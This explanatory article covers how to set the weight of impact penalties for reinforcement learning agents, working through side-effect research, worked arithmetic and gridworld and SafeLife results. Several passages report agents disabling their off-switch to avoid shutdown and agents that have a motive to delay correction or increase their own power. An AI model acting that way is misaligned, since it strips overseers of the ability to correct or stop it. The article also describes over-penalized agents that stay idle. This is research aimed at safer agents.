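# Setting the strength of impact penalties against task performance in AI agents

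## What the weight of an impact penalty does

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or agent, by reward. The designer writes a reward function, which scores the situations the agent brings about, and training searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. The score usually covers the task and little else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an example that later work often reused. A robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, since a detour takes time and the reward function gives the vase no value. The broken vase is a side effect, which is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. Side effects can also be neutral or good.

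A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it, and this works where software can check for the harm. In *RLVP* (2026), language-model agents gained reward for finishing a task and lost it for harmful steps along the way. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a small model trained this way took about a sixth as many harmful actions as one trained on outcomes alone. It finished 9.7% of the tasks, compared with 12.2% for the other model, a difference within the noise. Because both success rates were so low, the comparison shows little about how much the penalty would reduce a competent agent's success rate. On easier tasks, though, with rules such as not repeating a refused request, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high.

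All of this depends on knowing the harms beforehand. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every kind of "vase" in a large environment, where a robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls. They suggested penalizing change to the environment in general, reasoning that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so an unplanned change is more likely to hurt than help. They called the added term an impact regularizer, also known as an impact penalty.

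### The general formula

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reviewed the open problems of the approach. They worked from a formula that covers most proposals in the literature:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

The idea of an impact penalty goes back to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015), which defines the agent's utility as U = u − μR, where u is the task utility, R is the impact penalty and μ is its weight. The designer has to choose μ, as well as the baseline and deviation measure used to calculate R.

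The baseline is the state with which the penalty compares the actual one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy sushi restaurant to show a flaw in the obvious baseline, the agent's starting state. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt because the customer's meal would count as a change. Most later work therefore compares the actual state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This requires a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The hypothetical inaction can start from the beginning of the episode or from the agent's previous step. Neither version is safe everywhere, because an agent that does nothing while driving a car on a highway will probably crash it.

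The deviation measure turns the difference from the baseline into a number. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which averages how much harder each possible state has become for the agent to reach. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary rewards.

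The weight, λ, sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of deviation. Krakovna and colleagues explained its role with two cases. In one, the agent can save a little time by walking through a vase. In the other, it has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but rule out the omelette, while a weighted penalty can save the vase and allow the omelette. Suppose, for illustration, that walking through the vase gains 1 point of task reward, the omelette earns 20, and the broken vase and the broken eggs each count as a deviation of 0.5. The agent goes around the vase if 0.5λ is more than 1, and it still makes the omelette if 0.5λ is less than 20, so λ must be between 2 and 40.

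The same arithmetic works for a single task that the agent can do in a safe way or a harmful way. Suppose the safe way earns r at a deviation of D, the harmful way earns g more and adds h to the deviation, and doing nothing earns zero at zero deviation. The agent takes the safe way when λ is between g/h and r/D, takes the harmful way when λ is lower, and does nothing when λ is higher. The usable range is the set of weights between these two thresholds, and it can be empty.

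### Too little, too much, and in what units

According to Lindner and colleagues, a penalty with too small a weight may do little to reduce the risk of harmful side effects, while one with too large a weight suppresses changes that the task requires and makes the agent worse at its job. Overman and Bayati (2026) describe the same dilemma for today's software agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, and they criticize AUP for offering no principled way to select λ.

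The weight also converts deviation into the units of task reward. Task reward might be measured in points per delivery, and deviation in kilograms of waste or numbers of unreachable states, so subtracting one from the other makes sense only after a conversion. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ generally has to supply this conversion, although relative reachability and AUP ease the problem because both already measure a kind of utility. If a designer records waste in grams instead of kilograms, D and h become a thousand times larger and the usable values of λ become a thousand times smaller, even though the agent's situation hasn't changed.

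A particular λ is therefore hard to interpret. Turner and colleagues suggest that the weight loosely expresses how far the designer believes the task reward might be wrong, but this reading requires a common scale. Without one, a λ of 2 could mean deep distrust of the reward function in one system and almost complete trust in another.

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, found that the units problem also arises within the penalty. Their agents learned skills, reusable pieces of behaviour that each aim to change one variable in a small grid world, and paid a penalty for disturbing the other variables. Some variables were yes-or-no flags, while others, such as position, covered a wider range. The researchers therefore divided the penalty weight λ by each variable's range, so that no single variable could contribute more than λ to the penalty. They still used a weight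 of 10 for the two learning methods whose rewards were based on log-probabilities and 2 for the third, whose reward was a distance. The correction standardised only the penalty, so the weight still depended on the units of the reward.

They also varied the weight λ in one world, where the agent had to fetch treasure from a patch of mud and reach a corner after dirtying fewer than five cells. The agents could not do the task with λ at zero. Higher weights generally helped, and performance fell only slightly when the weight became too large. The set-up probably partly explains why the drop was slight. The task counted as done only if the agent kept its side effects small, so the penalty and the task largely favoured the same behaviour. The penalty also applied only while the agent was learning its skills, and an agent that incurs no penalty during the task itself has much less reason to stand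 still.

### A poor deviation measure

Everything so far assumes that the harmful option has the larger deviation. If it does not, h is zero or negative, and the penalty will not make the agent prefer the safe option, however large the weight.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to the production rate. Several reactions yield the product, each with a different mix of waste. The designer adds a penalty on the mass of waste released, with an idle plant as the baseline. Some of the waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic, but the penalty depends only on mass. The system therefore favors a reaction that combines high production with little waste by mass, even though that waste may be mostly toxic.

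To illustrate the effect of changing the weight, suppose a toxic reaction earns 100 points and releases 10 kg of waste, while a clean one earns 120 points and releases 30 kg of oxygen.

| Weight λ | Toxic reaction | Clean reaction | Idle plant | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 105 | 0 | runs the clean reaction |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 0 | runs the toxic reaction |
| 12 | −20 | −240 | 0 | shuts the plant |

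Here a cautious designer who raises the weight from 0.5 to 2 switches the plant from releasing oxygen to releasing poison. The low weight gives the right result only because the clean reaction is more productive. If the two reactions were equally productive, any positive weight below 10 would lead to the toxic one. Lindner and colleagues conclude that tuning the weight λ does not solve the problem satisfactorily, because the plant stands idle at a high weight and may release toxic waste otherwise.

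A measure can also fail by giving a harmful option and a safer one the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it back out. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side. One simple deviation measure is based only on how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, and it reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible move. Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box even if it moves the box back. Both routes therefore get the same penalty, and the agent prefers the shorter one at any weight. Changing the baseline did not help, but using relative reachability as the measure did, because a box in a corner puts many more states out of reach than a box pushed aside.

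An impact measure has to reflect somehow that people care about some changes far more than others. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat Armstrong's argument against using a more physical, and so more neutral, measure. An AI's actions might unbalance the Earth very slightly, which would shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be a trivial impact by comparison.

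Lindner and colleagues add that a penalty on every kind of change also discourages improvements. If the plant's controller found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would push it to leave the gas alone. AUP allows some flexibility because the designer can pick auxiliary rewards that reflect which changes matter. But the designer must then write down those values correctly for every state the agent could reach, which is very close to the problem the penalty was supposed to avoid.

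### Environments where every action changes almost everything

Even a good impact measure can have problems if the environment magnifies small disturbances. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that, physically, everything an agent does or fails to do has an impact. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The consequences are large, but nobody would want the AI to treat breakfast as a high-impact act, because many other trivial events could have swung the same election.

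According to Lindner and colleagues, an agent in a chaotic environment does nothing unless the penalty weight λ is small. The state after any action differs greatly from the state after a no-op, so every action incurs a large penalty. Once the designer lowers λ enough for the agent to act, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm, because harmful actions are penalized only slightly more than harmless ones.

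In the terms used earlier, D has become enormous. Suppose a useful errand earns 10 points and, through its effects on the weather, has a deviation of 1,000. A harmful shortcut earns 1 point more and adds 5 to the deviation. λ must exceed 1/5 to rule out the shortcut and stay below 10/1,000 to leave the errand worth doing, so no value satisfies both conditions. As the designer lowers λ, the agent does nothing until λ reaches about 0.011 and then goes straight to the harmful shortcut.

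Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a different failure. If the measure has a ceiling and every option reaches it, including inaction, the penalty no longer affects the agent's choice. Whether an agent does nothing or acts without restraint therefore depends partly on whether the measure gives inaction a lower penalty. The entry also warns that an agent with a crude model of the world looks well restrained in training because it sees few consequences of its actions, and that problems start when its model improves. Lindner and colleagues likewise expect the pull towards inaction to grow as the agent gets better at prediction, but they advise against limiting this ability because the agent needs it to foresee side effects. A weight that suits one agent may therefore not suit a successor that predicts better.

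The problem is limited, because it depends on how sensitive the environment is to typical actions, such as moving about, that the agent needs for many tasks. If only an unusual action, such as firing a weapon, has runaway effects, a penalty that blocks it barely reduces task performance. The designer can also describe the world in coarser terms, so that small disturbances don't register, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed. Lindner and colleagues see some use in this but object that chaotic effects, such as a change in the weather, can alter coarse features too, and that an advanced system may revise its own features.

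Lindner and colleagues find more promise in another idea from Armstrong and Levinstein, comparing probabilities instead of single histories. The agent would estimate how likely each outcome is if it acts and if it does not, averaging over all outside disturbances. A voter's breakfast would then count as having little impact on a close election, because the election could go either way whatever the voter ate. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

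### What Lindner and colleagues propose

Their paper mostly describes the difficulty of setting the weight, λ, and gives no rule for choosing it. They mention that λ can be read as the Lagrange multiplier of a constraint, and they argue that the common practice of lowering it until the agent performs is insufficient in general. Two years later, Naiff and Goel still called it an open problem to make a penalty work as a satisfactory constraint, even with a correct measure of impact.

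Lindner and colleagues instead recommend that designers work more closely with the system, revising the baseline, the measure and the weight together over a series of test environments that increasingly resemble the real one. The designer of an AI that trades financial assets, for example, would run it on historical data and then give it deliberately extreme inputs. Lindner and colleagues also want research on tools, including methods for interpreting and verifying machine-learning models, that help designers predict how a system will react in new situations. Such tools would make a bad weight easier to notice, but they would help with the chemical plant only if somebody thought to check what was in the waste.

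Their other proposal is that a high penalty could be a signal to ask the designer for feedback, especially when an action promises both a lot of task reward and a large impact. The plant's controller would report the planned reaction, and an engineer could point out that the waste was toxic. Arbital similarly suggests listing a plan's largest effects for human operators to review. Asking makes the outcome depend somewhat less on λ, because a person can tell good changes from bad ones when the measure can't. The agent still needs a threshold for when to ask, and in a chaotic environment a poor measure would lead it to ask the engineer about every move.

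## Choosing a scale and a starting value

A weight is easier to choose if the penalty has no units. AUP, which penalizes changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals, is nearly unitless because it measures each change as a fraction of what the agent could already achieve. The designer still has to choose the weight, but in some environments this scaling provides an upper limit to start from.

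### Turning the penalty into a ratio

The designer first supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which Turner and colleagues generated at random in their experiments. For each of these rewards the agent learns Q(s, a), the total it could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount rate γ just below 1. The penalty adds up how far an action moves these values, compared with doing nothing:

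penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary rewards of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|

The size of this number means little by itself. Doubling every number in a reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so the designer could just as well have written the auxiliary rewards twice as large, and the penalty would have doubled. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by the sum of the no-op values:

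total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / sum of Q(s, no-op)

Suppose two auxiliary rewards have no-op values of 4 and 6, and an action changes these values to 3 and 6.5. The penalty is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the scale is 10 and the ratio is 0.15. If the designer multiplies both auxiliary rewards by 100, the penalty becomes 150 and the scale 1,000, but the ratio is still 0.15.

Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards shouldn't affect how impact is measured, since the agent gets it whatever it does, but it raises all the values. If it raises each of them by 10, the penalty in the example is still 1.5 but the scale grows to 30, so the ratio drops to 0.05.

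Turner and colleagues avoid this by instead dividing by the penalty of some mild action, such as making one paperclip. The constant then cancels out of both differences, and the ratio measures impact in multiples of the mild action's impact. If the mild action has a penalty of 0.1, the action in the example scores 15 instead of 0.15. On this scale, λ is the task reward that the agent will give up to avoid one mild action's worth of impact. The designer has to find an action that is mild in every state but never has a penalty of exactly zero.

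### Why the agent stops at λ = 1

In most of the test levels that Turner and colleagues used, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. The agent can't collect auxiliary reward after that, so every Q(s, a) for the final move is 0. In the example, the penalty for finishing would be |0 − 4| + |0 − 6| = 10. This equals the scale, so the ratio is 1 whatever the auxiliary rewards are. The agent's net reward is 1 − λ for reaching a goal worth 1 and 0 for standing still, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

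In the notation of the previous section, r and D are both 1, so the upper end of the usable range is r/D = 1. The designer knows this before training. The true limit may be slightly lower, since the steps on the way to the goal can have penalties too.

The lower end of the range is unknown because it depends on how much a harmful shortcut changes the auxiliary values. The upper limit is unrelated to harm. An action can't reduce a value by more than its full amount, so the ratio for a loss of ability can't exceed 1, and the agent incurs this maximum even for completing a harmless errand. This limit doesn't apply to tasks that continue after the agent reaches its goal.

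### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. Completing the task earned 1 point. Causing the side effect subtracted 2 points from a performance score hidden from the agent, so completing the task without the side effect scored 1, doing nothing scored 0 and completing the task with the side effect scored −1.

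Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary rewards, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. The agent trained for 6,000 episodes and moved at random for the first 4,000 to learn the auxiliary values. The default settings were λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996. One version of AUP compared each action with a single no-op. Another had a perfect model of the level and compared the situations nine steps ahead.

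| Level | Side effect | No penalty | AUP, one-step comparison | AUP, nine-step planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Damage | bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Correction | disabling the off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Offset | putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt | passes | passes | passes |
| Interference | stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

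Turner and colleagues then varied λ, γ and the number of auxiliary rewards for the one-step version. In Options, the agent began pushing the crate into the corner again when λ was small, and it stopped finishing the task when λ was above 1, as the arithmetic predicts. They concluded that a designer can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent becomes effective, with less risk of deploying one that is too bold. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the same experiments but states this conclusion without "seemingly".

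When the discount rate γ is low, the auxiliary values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so ordinary movement incurs a substantial penalty. A designer who changes γ may therefore have to choose λ again. Just five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

Changing λ can't fix the agent's failure in the Correction environment, where the agent is shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch at once has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the values of being on and being off differ by 250. Dividing by 249 and multiplying by 0.67 reduces the penalty to less than 0.003 points, while the goal is worth 1.

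Turner and colleagues found that this agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At those weights, finishing the task brings no net reward, so the agent presumably has no reason to stay on. The planning version looks far enough ahead to account for the shutdown, and it left the switch alone with λ at 0.67.

A weight of 0.67 worked in all five levels, which is encouraging, but the levels had a lot in common. Each had a task reward of 1, one possible side effect and a few dozen states. The experiments show that a usable range of weights exists in such worlds, but they are weak evidence about where that range would be in a factory.

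### What the ratio leaves open

Dividing the penalty by a scale adjusts for the size of the auxiliary rewards but not the size of the task reward. Turner and colleagues proved that a designer who multiplies the task reward by some number must multiply λ by the same number to keep the agent's best behaviour the same. Their λ of 0.67 would become 33.5 if the reward for reaching the goal were 50 instead of 1.

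Krakovna and colleagues gave a reward of 50 points for reaching the goal and searched for a weight among eight values from 0.1 to 300. If the goal were worth 1, the equivalent range would be 0.002 to 6. The appropriate weight also depends on the deviation measure. When Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability alongside AUP, they gave relative reachability a λ of 0.2. Relative reachability averages over states, while AUP adds up changes in value before dividing, so this choice of λ doesn't mean that they trusted the task reward more in that condition.

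Later versions of AUP drop the division. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) averages the changes over the auxiliary rewards, and Overman and Bayati leave the scale out because their method adjusts λ during operation. Turner's dissertation gives the divided and averaged formulas in consecutive chapters, under the same name and with the same symbol λ.

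In the two-reward example, the average change is 0.75 and the ratio is 0.15. A λ of 0.67 on the ratio reduces the total reward by about 0.1, as does a λ of 0.134 in the averaged formula. The conversion factor between these weights is the average no-op value, which is 5 here but differs from state to state, so no fixed factor converts one weight into the other.

The penalty is also no longer capped at 1. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.996, the average no-op value can be as high as 250. Ending the episode could then incur a penalty of 250, and the agent might avoid finishing at any λ above 0.004. Copying the λ of 0.67 from the first AUP paper into the averaged formula could easily produce an agent that never moves.

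### A weight derived from the time of correction

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derived a weight mathematically. In their model, the agent does not know its true goal at first, but it knows how likely each possible goal is. At each step, the designer reveals the true goal with probability p, so the average wait is 1/p steps. Once the goal is revealed, the agent pursues it as well as possible. Because p is the same at every step, the agent's best behaviour depends only on its current state, not on how long it has waited.

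One analogy compares the agent to an empty restaurant. If the first customer will arrive any minute, the kitchen should prepare for a wide range of orders. If nobody is coming for hours, it can do other work.

The derivation has three steps. In each state, the agent either carries on without a correction, with probability 1 − p, or learns the true goal, with probability p. If it carries on, it earns the average reward, taken over all the possible goals. If it learns the goal, it can earn the attainable value, which is the most that it can still collect under that goal. It should therefore maximize

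(1 − p) × average reward + p × average attainable value.

Next, subtract p times the attainable value that the agent would have had if it had done nothing since the start. No action can change this amount, so the best behaviour is the same as before. Finally, divide everything by 1 − p:

average reward − p/(1 − p) × (attainable value after inaction − attainable value now)

This has the form of a task reward minus an impact penalty with weight λ = p/(1 − p). Since the average wait is 1/p steps, λ also equals 1/(average wait − 1).

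The discount rate also changes, from γ to (1 − p)γ, because any step might be the last one before the correction. The attainable values inside the brackets still use γ because they cover the time after the correction. Adopting the weight without changing the outer discount rate solves a different problem.

| Average wait (steps) | p | Weight λ | Discount rate if γ = 0.996 | Total cost of permanently losing 1 point of attainable value |
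|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.498 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 1/11 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.96 |
| 101 | 1/101 | 0.01 | 0.986 | 0.71 |

The weight falls a hundredfold down the table as the correction comes later, but this doesn't allow much more damage. The baseline here is inaction since the start, so an agent that permanently destroys something incurs the penalty at every step until the correction. A longer wait means a smaller penalty per step but more steps, so the discounted total in the last column falls only from 0.99 to 0.71.

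AUP normally compares each action with a no-op at the same step, so it penalizes a change only once. If a designer used the derived weight of 0.01 in AUP, it would penalize a permanent loss of 1 point by 0.01, whereas the derivation gives a penalty of 0.71. The formula p/(1 − p) therefore doesn't directly give a weight for AUP, even though the two expressions look alike. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing method as a solution to their problem.

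### What the derivation assumes

The agent needs a probability for every goal the designer might have. Turner and colleagues concede that these probabilities are also hard to specify, although a rough distribution may be easier to write down than a single correct reward function.

The agent also can't affect when the correction comes. Real agents might be able to, and the formula would give them a motive to do so. The difference in the brackets can be positive or negative, so an agent gets a bonus for becoming more able to achieve the possible goals. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that increases its own power in a shared environment may prevent people from correcting it.

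AUP takes the absolute value so that it penalizes gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. For an agent about to be shut down, evading shutdown would greatly increase its ability to achieve almost any goal, and AUP penalizes that increase. In the 2019 gridworlds, a version of AUP that penalized only losses disabled its off-switch. Taking the absolute value loses the link to the derivation but makes the agent easier to switch off.

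The experiments in the 2022 paper don't test the derived weight. Turner and colleagues ran AUP in Options and Damage, revealed the true goal at step 10, and scored the agent on its reward before then plus what it could still earn afterwards. The derivation gives a weight of 1/9 for an average wait of 10 steps, but they used 0.01. They also multiplied the task reward by 0.004, because the agent could stay on the goal and keep collecting reward. By the scaling rule, this combination is like using a weight of 2.5 with the original task reward.

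When the true goal was to finish without the side effect, AUP beat an agent with no penalty by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. The margins are probably this large because the 2-point loss recurs at every later step. When the true goal was the exact opposite, AUP lost by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage. The score therefore reflects the side effects that the levels were built to test. Over 1,000 random goals, however, AUP did better 78% of the time in Options but only 49% in Damage.

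### Doubt about the reward, or a prior

Turner and colleagues had earlier suggested that λ loosely expresses the designer's doubt about the task reward. This is similar to the derivation but leads to different weights, because in the derivation λ depends only on timing. Two designers who are equally unsure of their goals should use different weights if one will correct the agent within minutes and the other within a year.

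The designer's uncertainty about the goal affects the set of possible goals rather than the weight. If the designer is certain of the goal, the weight is still p/(1 − p), but the penalty protects only the agent's ability to achieve that goal, and the agent behaves as it would without a penalty. A less certain designer includes more goals, so the penalty covers more of the agent's surroundings.

This works only if the average reward already reflects everything the designer might care about. In practice, designers use the task reward instead, and a box-moving robot's task reward gives a vase no value. An average over what the designer might want would give the vase some value, even before any correction. The penalty has to make up for this omission, which is a reason to set λ higher than the value based on correction time. Interpreting λ as doubt helps explain why it should be higher, but not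 by how much.

Lindner and colleagues mention another interpretation, from Bayesian statistics, in which the penalty encodes prior knowledge and λ controls how far the evidence can move the conclusion from that prior. Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20°C and a cheap thermometer shows 26°C. A standard estimate is the temperature m that minimizes (26 − m)² + λ(m − 20)². The estimate is 23°C when λ is 1 and 21°C when λ is 5. For an impact penalty, the baseline corresponds to the expected temperature and the task reward to the thermometer reading.

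In the thermometer example, λ equals the variance of the thermometer's error divided by the variance of the prior guess. A statistician can estimate the error variance by checking the thermometer against a better one. An agent's designer would need a comparable record of how far earlier task rewards differed from what people wanted, measured in the same units as the penalty. Without that record, the designer can conclude from the Bayesian reading only that λ should be higher when the task reward seems less reliable.

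## Searching for a weight that works

Theory gives at best a rough starting value for the weight, λ, so designers usually find it by trial. They start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it step by step until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggested this method after their gridworld sweep. Starting too high only takes extra time, and it reduces the risk of the serious harm an agent can cause when λ is too low.

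There is usually a starting value of the penalty weight λ high enough that the agent does nothing. Overman and Bayati prove this for an agent with finitely many states and actions, provided that every action except the no-op has some penalty. In that case, λ is high enough once it reaches the largest gain in utility per unit of penalty that any action offers. It is harder to know how fast to lower λ from there.

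### Jumping over the usable range

Armstrong and Levinstein considered this procedure in their original paper but did not think it especially safe. Designers know little about the right weight, so they know little about how quickly to approach it. A designer might lower the weight a million times while the agent does nothing, then skip every safe value in one step. Lindner and colleagues repeat the objection and extend it to other common ways of tuning a parameter.

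Suppose an agent can choose among three plans. Doing nothing has zero utility and zero impact. A reasonable plan has a utility of 0.6 and an impact of 1. A catastrophic plan has a utility of 1, because the task reward does not count the harm.

The agent prefers the reasonable plan to doing nothing when λ is below 0.6. It prefers the catastrophe to the reasonable plan when λ is below 0.4/(catastrophe's impact − 1), which is the catastrophe's extra utility divided by its extra impact.

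| Impact of the catastrophe | Does nothing | Chooses the reasonable plan | Chooses the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | λ above 0.6 | λ from 0.044 to 0.6 | λ below 0.044 |
| 2 | λ above 0.6 | λ from 0.4 to 0.6 | λ below 0.4 |
| 1.5 | λ above 0.67 | never | λ below 0.67 |

A designer who starts with a penalty weight of 1 and subtracts 0.35 each time tries 1, 0.65 and 0.30. If the catastrophe has an impact of 10, the agent chooses the reasonable plan at 0.30. If the impact is 2, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe, although the designer would have found the usable range with steps of 0.1.

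If the impact is 1.5, smaller steps don't help, because the catastrophe then yields 0.67 of utility per unit of impact and the reasonable plan only 0.6. Any weight low enough to make the reasonable plan worthwhile makes the catastrophe even more worthwhile, so no weight can separate the two plans, though a cap on impact still could.

Armstrong and Levinstein thought the central problem was that there might be no workable weight. People may report and comment on anything they know an AI has done, and the news could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If every useful act has consequences on that scale, the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

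### How far away the catastrophes must be

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) gives conditions under which a careful search will not jump over the usable range of weights. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, lead author of the AUP papers. The post uses an exchange rate R = 1/λ, so lowering the weight means raising R.

In one of its examples, someone can earn $20 by mowing a lawn for an hour, $15 by tending a garden for an hour, or $45 by delivering newspapers for four hours. Money represents utility, hours represent impact, and λ is the value the person puts on an hour. If that value is above $20, the person does nothing, and if it is just below $20, the person mows the lawn.

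The newspaper round is a better choice than mowing only when an hour of the person's time is worth less than $8.33, because it takes three more hours and pays only $25 more. This threshold is lower than the round's average pay of $11.25 an hour. The garden is never the best choice, because mowing pays more for the same time.

The agent prefers a plan with more utility and more impact over another when R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. As R rises, the agent therefore moves through plans in a fixed order. It starts with the highest-utility plan among those with the least impact, ends with a plan of maximum utility, and never returns to a plan it has left. The designer wants a reasonable plan to come well before any catastrophic one in this order.

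TurnTrout calls the order α-buffered if catastrophes need an R at least 1 + α times as high as the R by which the agent chooses a reasonable plan. The test for this assumes that utility runs from 0 to 1, and it combines two bounds:

- Suppose the reasonable plans in the order have utilities from a lowest to a highest value and impacts of at most I. The best of them beats every plan below the reasonable level once R exceeds I/(highest − lowest), because it adds at most I of impact and gains at least that much utility.
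- Suppose every catastrophe has an impact of at least C. None of them can beat doing nothing until R exceeds C, because the most utility a plan can gain is 1.

Dividing the second bound by the first gives the guaranteed buffer:

1 + α = (C/I) × (highest − lowest reasonable utility)

In TurnTrout's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, and the reasonable plans differ in utility by 0.3. The catastrophe's R must therefore be at least 10 × 0.3 = 3 times higher. The guarantee improves if the designer compares the catastrophe with a reasonable plan rather than with inaction. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, the factor is (10 − 1) × 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 4.5. TurnTrout thinks even a factor of 3 is probably more than a designer needs.

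The test is conservative. In the three-plan example with a catastrophic impact of 10, suppose any plan with a utility of 0.3 to 0.6 counts as reasonable. The simpler formula guarantees a factor of 3, while the actual factor is 0.6/0.044, or about 13.5. The guarantee is lower because it also covers plans the designer hasn't listed. With a catastrophic impact of 2, neither formula guarantees a usable range, even though a narrow one exists.

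### Step size and the first trial

Because the buffer is a ratio, a step's size matters only relative to the current weight. Subtracting 0.35 from 1 divides λ by about 1.5, but subtracting 0.35 from 0.4 divides it by 8. If the buffer is guaranteed to be a factor of 3, a designer can halve λ at each trial without skipping the weights that produce reasonable plans.

TurnTrout instead suggests starting R at a fixed amount and adding that same amount at each step. The first step doubles R and each later step raises it by a smaller proportion, so a buffer of 2 is enough. This is slower than doubling each time, since getting from 1 to 1,000 takes 999 additions but only 10 doublings.

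The starting value must also be safe, and the buffer doesn't ensure this. In an exercise by TurnTrout, a team has proved that its AI has a buffer of 2 and plans to start at R = 1, but nobody has shown that R = 1 is safe. If the team in the three-plan example measured impact in units a hundred times larger, the reasonable plan would have an impact of 0.01 and the catastrophe 0.1. The usable range for λ would move from 0.044–0.6 to 4.4–60, and the agent would choose the catastrophe on the first trial.

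TurnTrout's solution starts with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip. Since no plan can gain more than 1 in utility, the agent rejects every plan with more impact than that. The first trial is therefore about as safe as making a paperclip, whatever units impact is measured in.

A designer needs four numbers: the smallest impact of a catastrophe, the largest impact of a reasonable plan, and the highest and lowest utility of the reasonable plans. With good estimates of these, the designer can skip the search and set R to I/(highest utility − lowest utility). TurnTrout concedes that people will still have to estimate the ratio of the first number to the second informally. If the deviation measure is poor, as in the chemical plant where the toxic reaction releases less waste, this ratio is below 1 and there is no buffer.

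Utility also needs an upper limit. Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, worried that a plan with enormous impact could have even greater utility, which would exceed its penalty at almost any weight. TurnTrout replied that the argument assumes bounded utility. Armstrong and Levinstein had also required this, and added that the agent should be able to get close to the maximum without much difficulty.

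### Sweeps in SafeLife

TurnTrout's results apply to an agent that finds the best plan at every weight, which trained agents often fail to do. SafeLife, a game that *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced for testing side effects, shows how much this matters.

SafeLife takes place on a grid of cells that live or die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks around and can add or remove cells next to it. It earns points for creating patterns on blue squares, removing red cells or reaching an exit. Green patterns earn no points, but they are fragile and often in the way. The side-effect score compares the green cells after the agent has acted with how they would have been without the agent.

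Wainwright and Eckersley subtracted λ from the reward for every cell that the agent changed from its starting state and gave λ back if it restored the cell. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels per task. Some levels had spawners, which create new yellow cells at random. The percentages below show how much of the task the agent completed and how much it disturbed the patterns, relative to the maximum possible.

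| λ | Removal: task / green damage | Creation: task / green damage | Removal with spawners: task / green damage / yellow disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% / 27% | 48% / 35% | 76% / 28% / 9% |
| 0.5 | 70% / 21% | 48% / 33% | 70% / 23% / 91% |
| 1 | 70% / 19% | 42% / 21% | 29% / 10% / 87% |
| 1.5 | 49% / 12% | 26% / 13% | 1% / 1% / 11% |

Wainwright and Eckersley thought λ = 1 was a good compromise on the levels without spawners, although the agents still did a lot of damage. With spawners, the same weight cut removal from 76% to 29%. The penalty also made the agents destroy new yellow cells to bring the grid closer to its starting state. In a navigation task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a λ of 0.1 reduced completion from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage. Part of the trouble came from using the starting state as the penalty's baseline, not from the weight.

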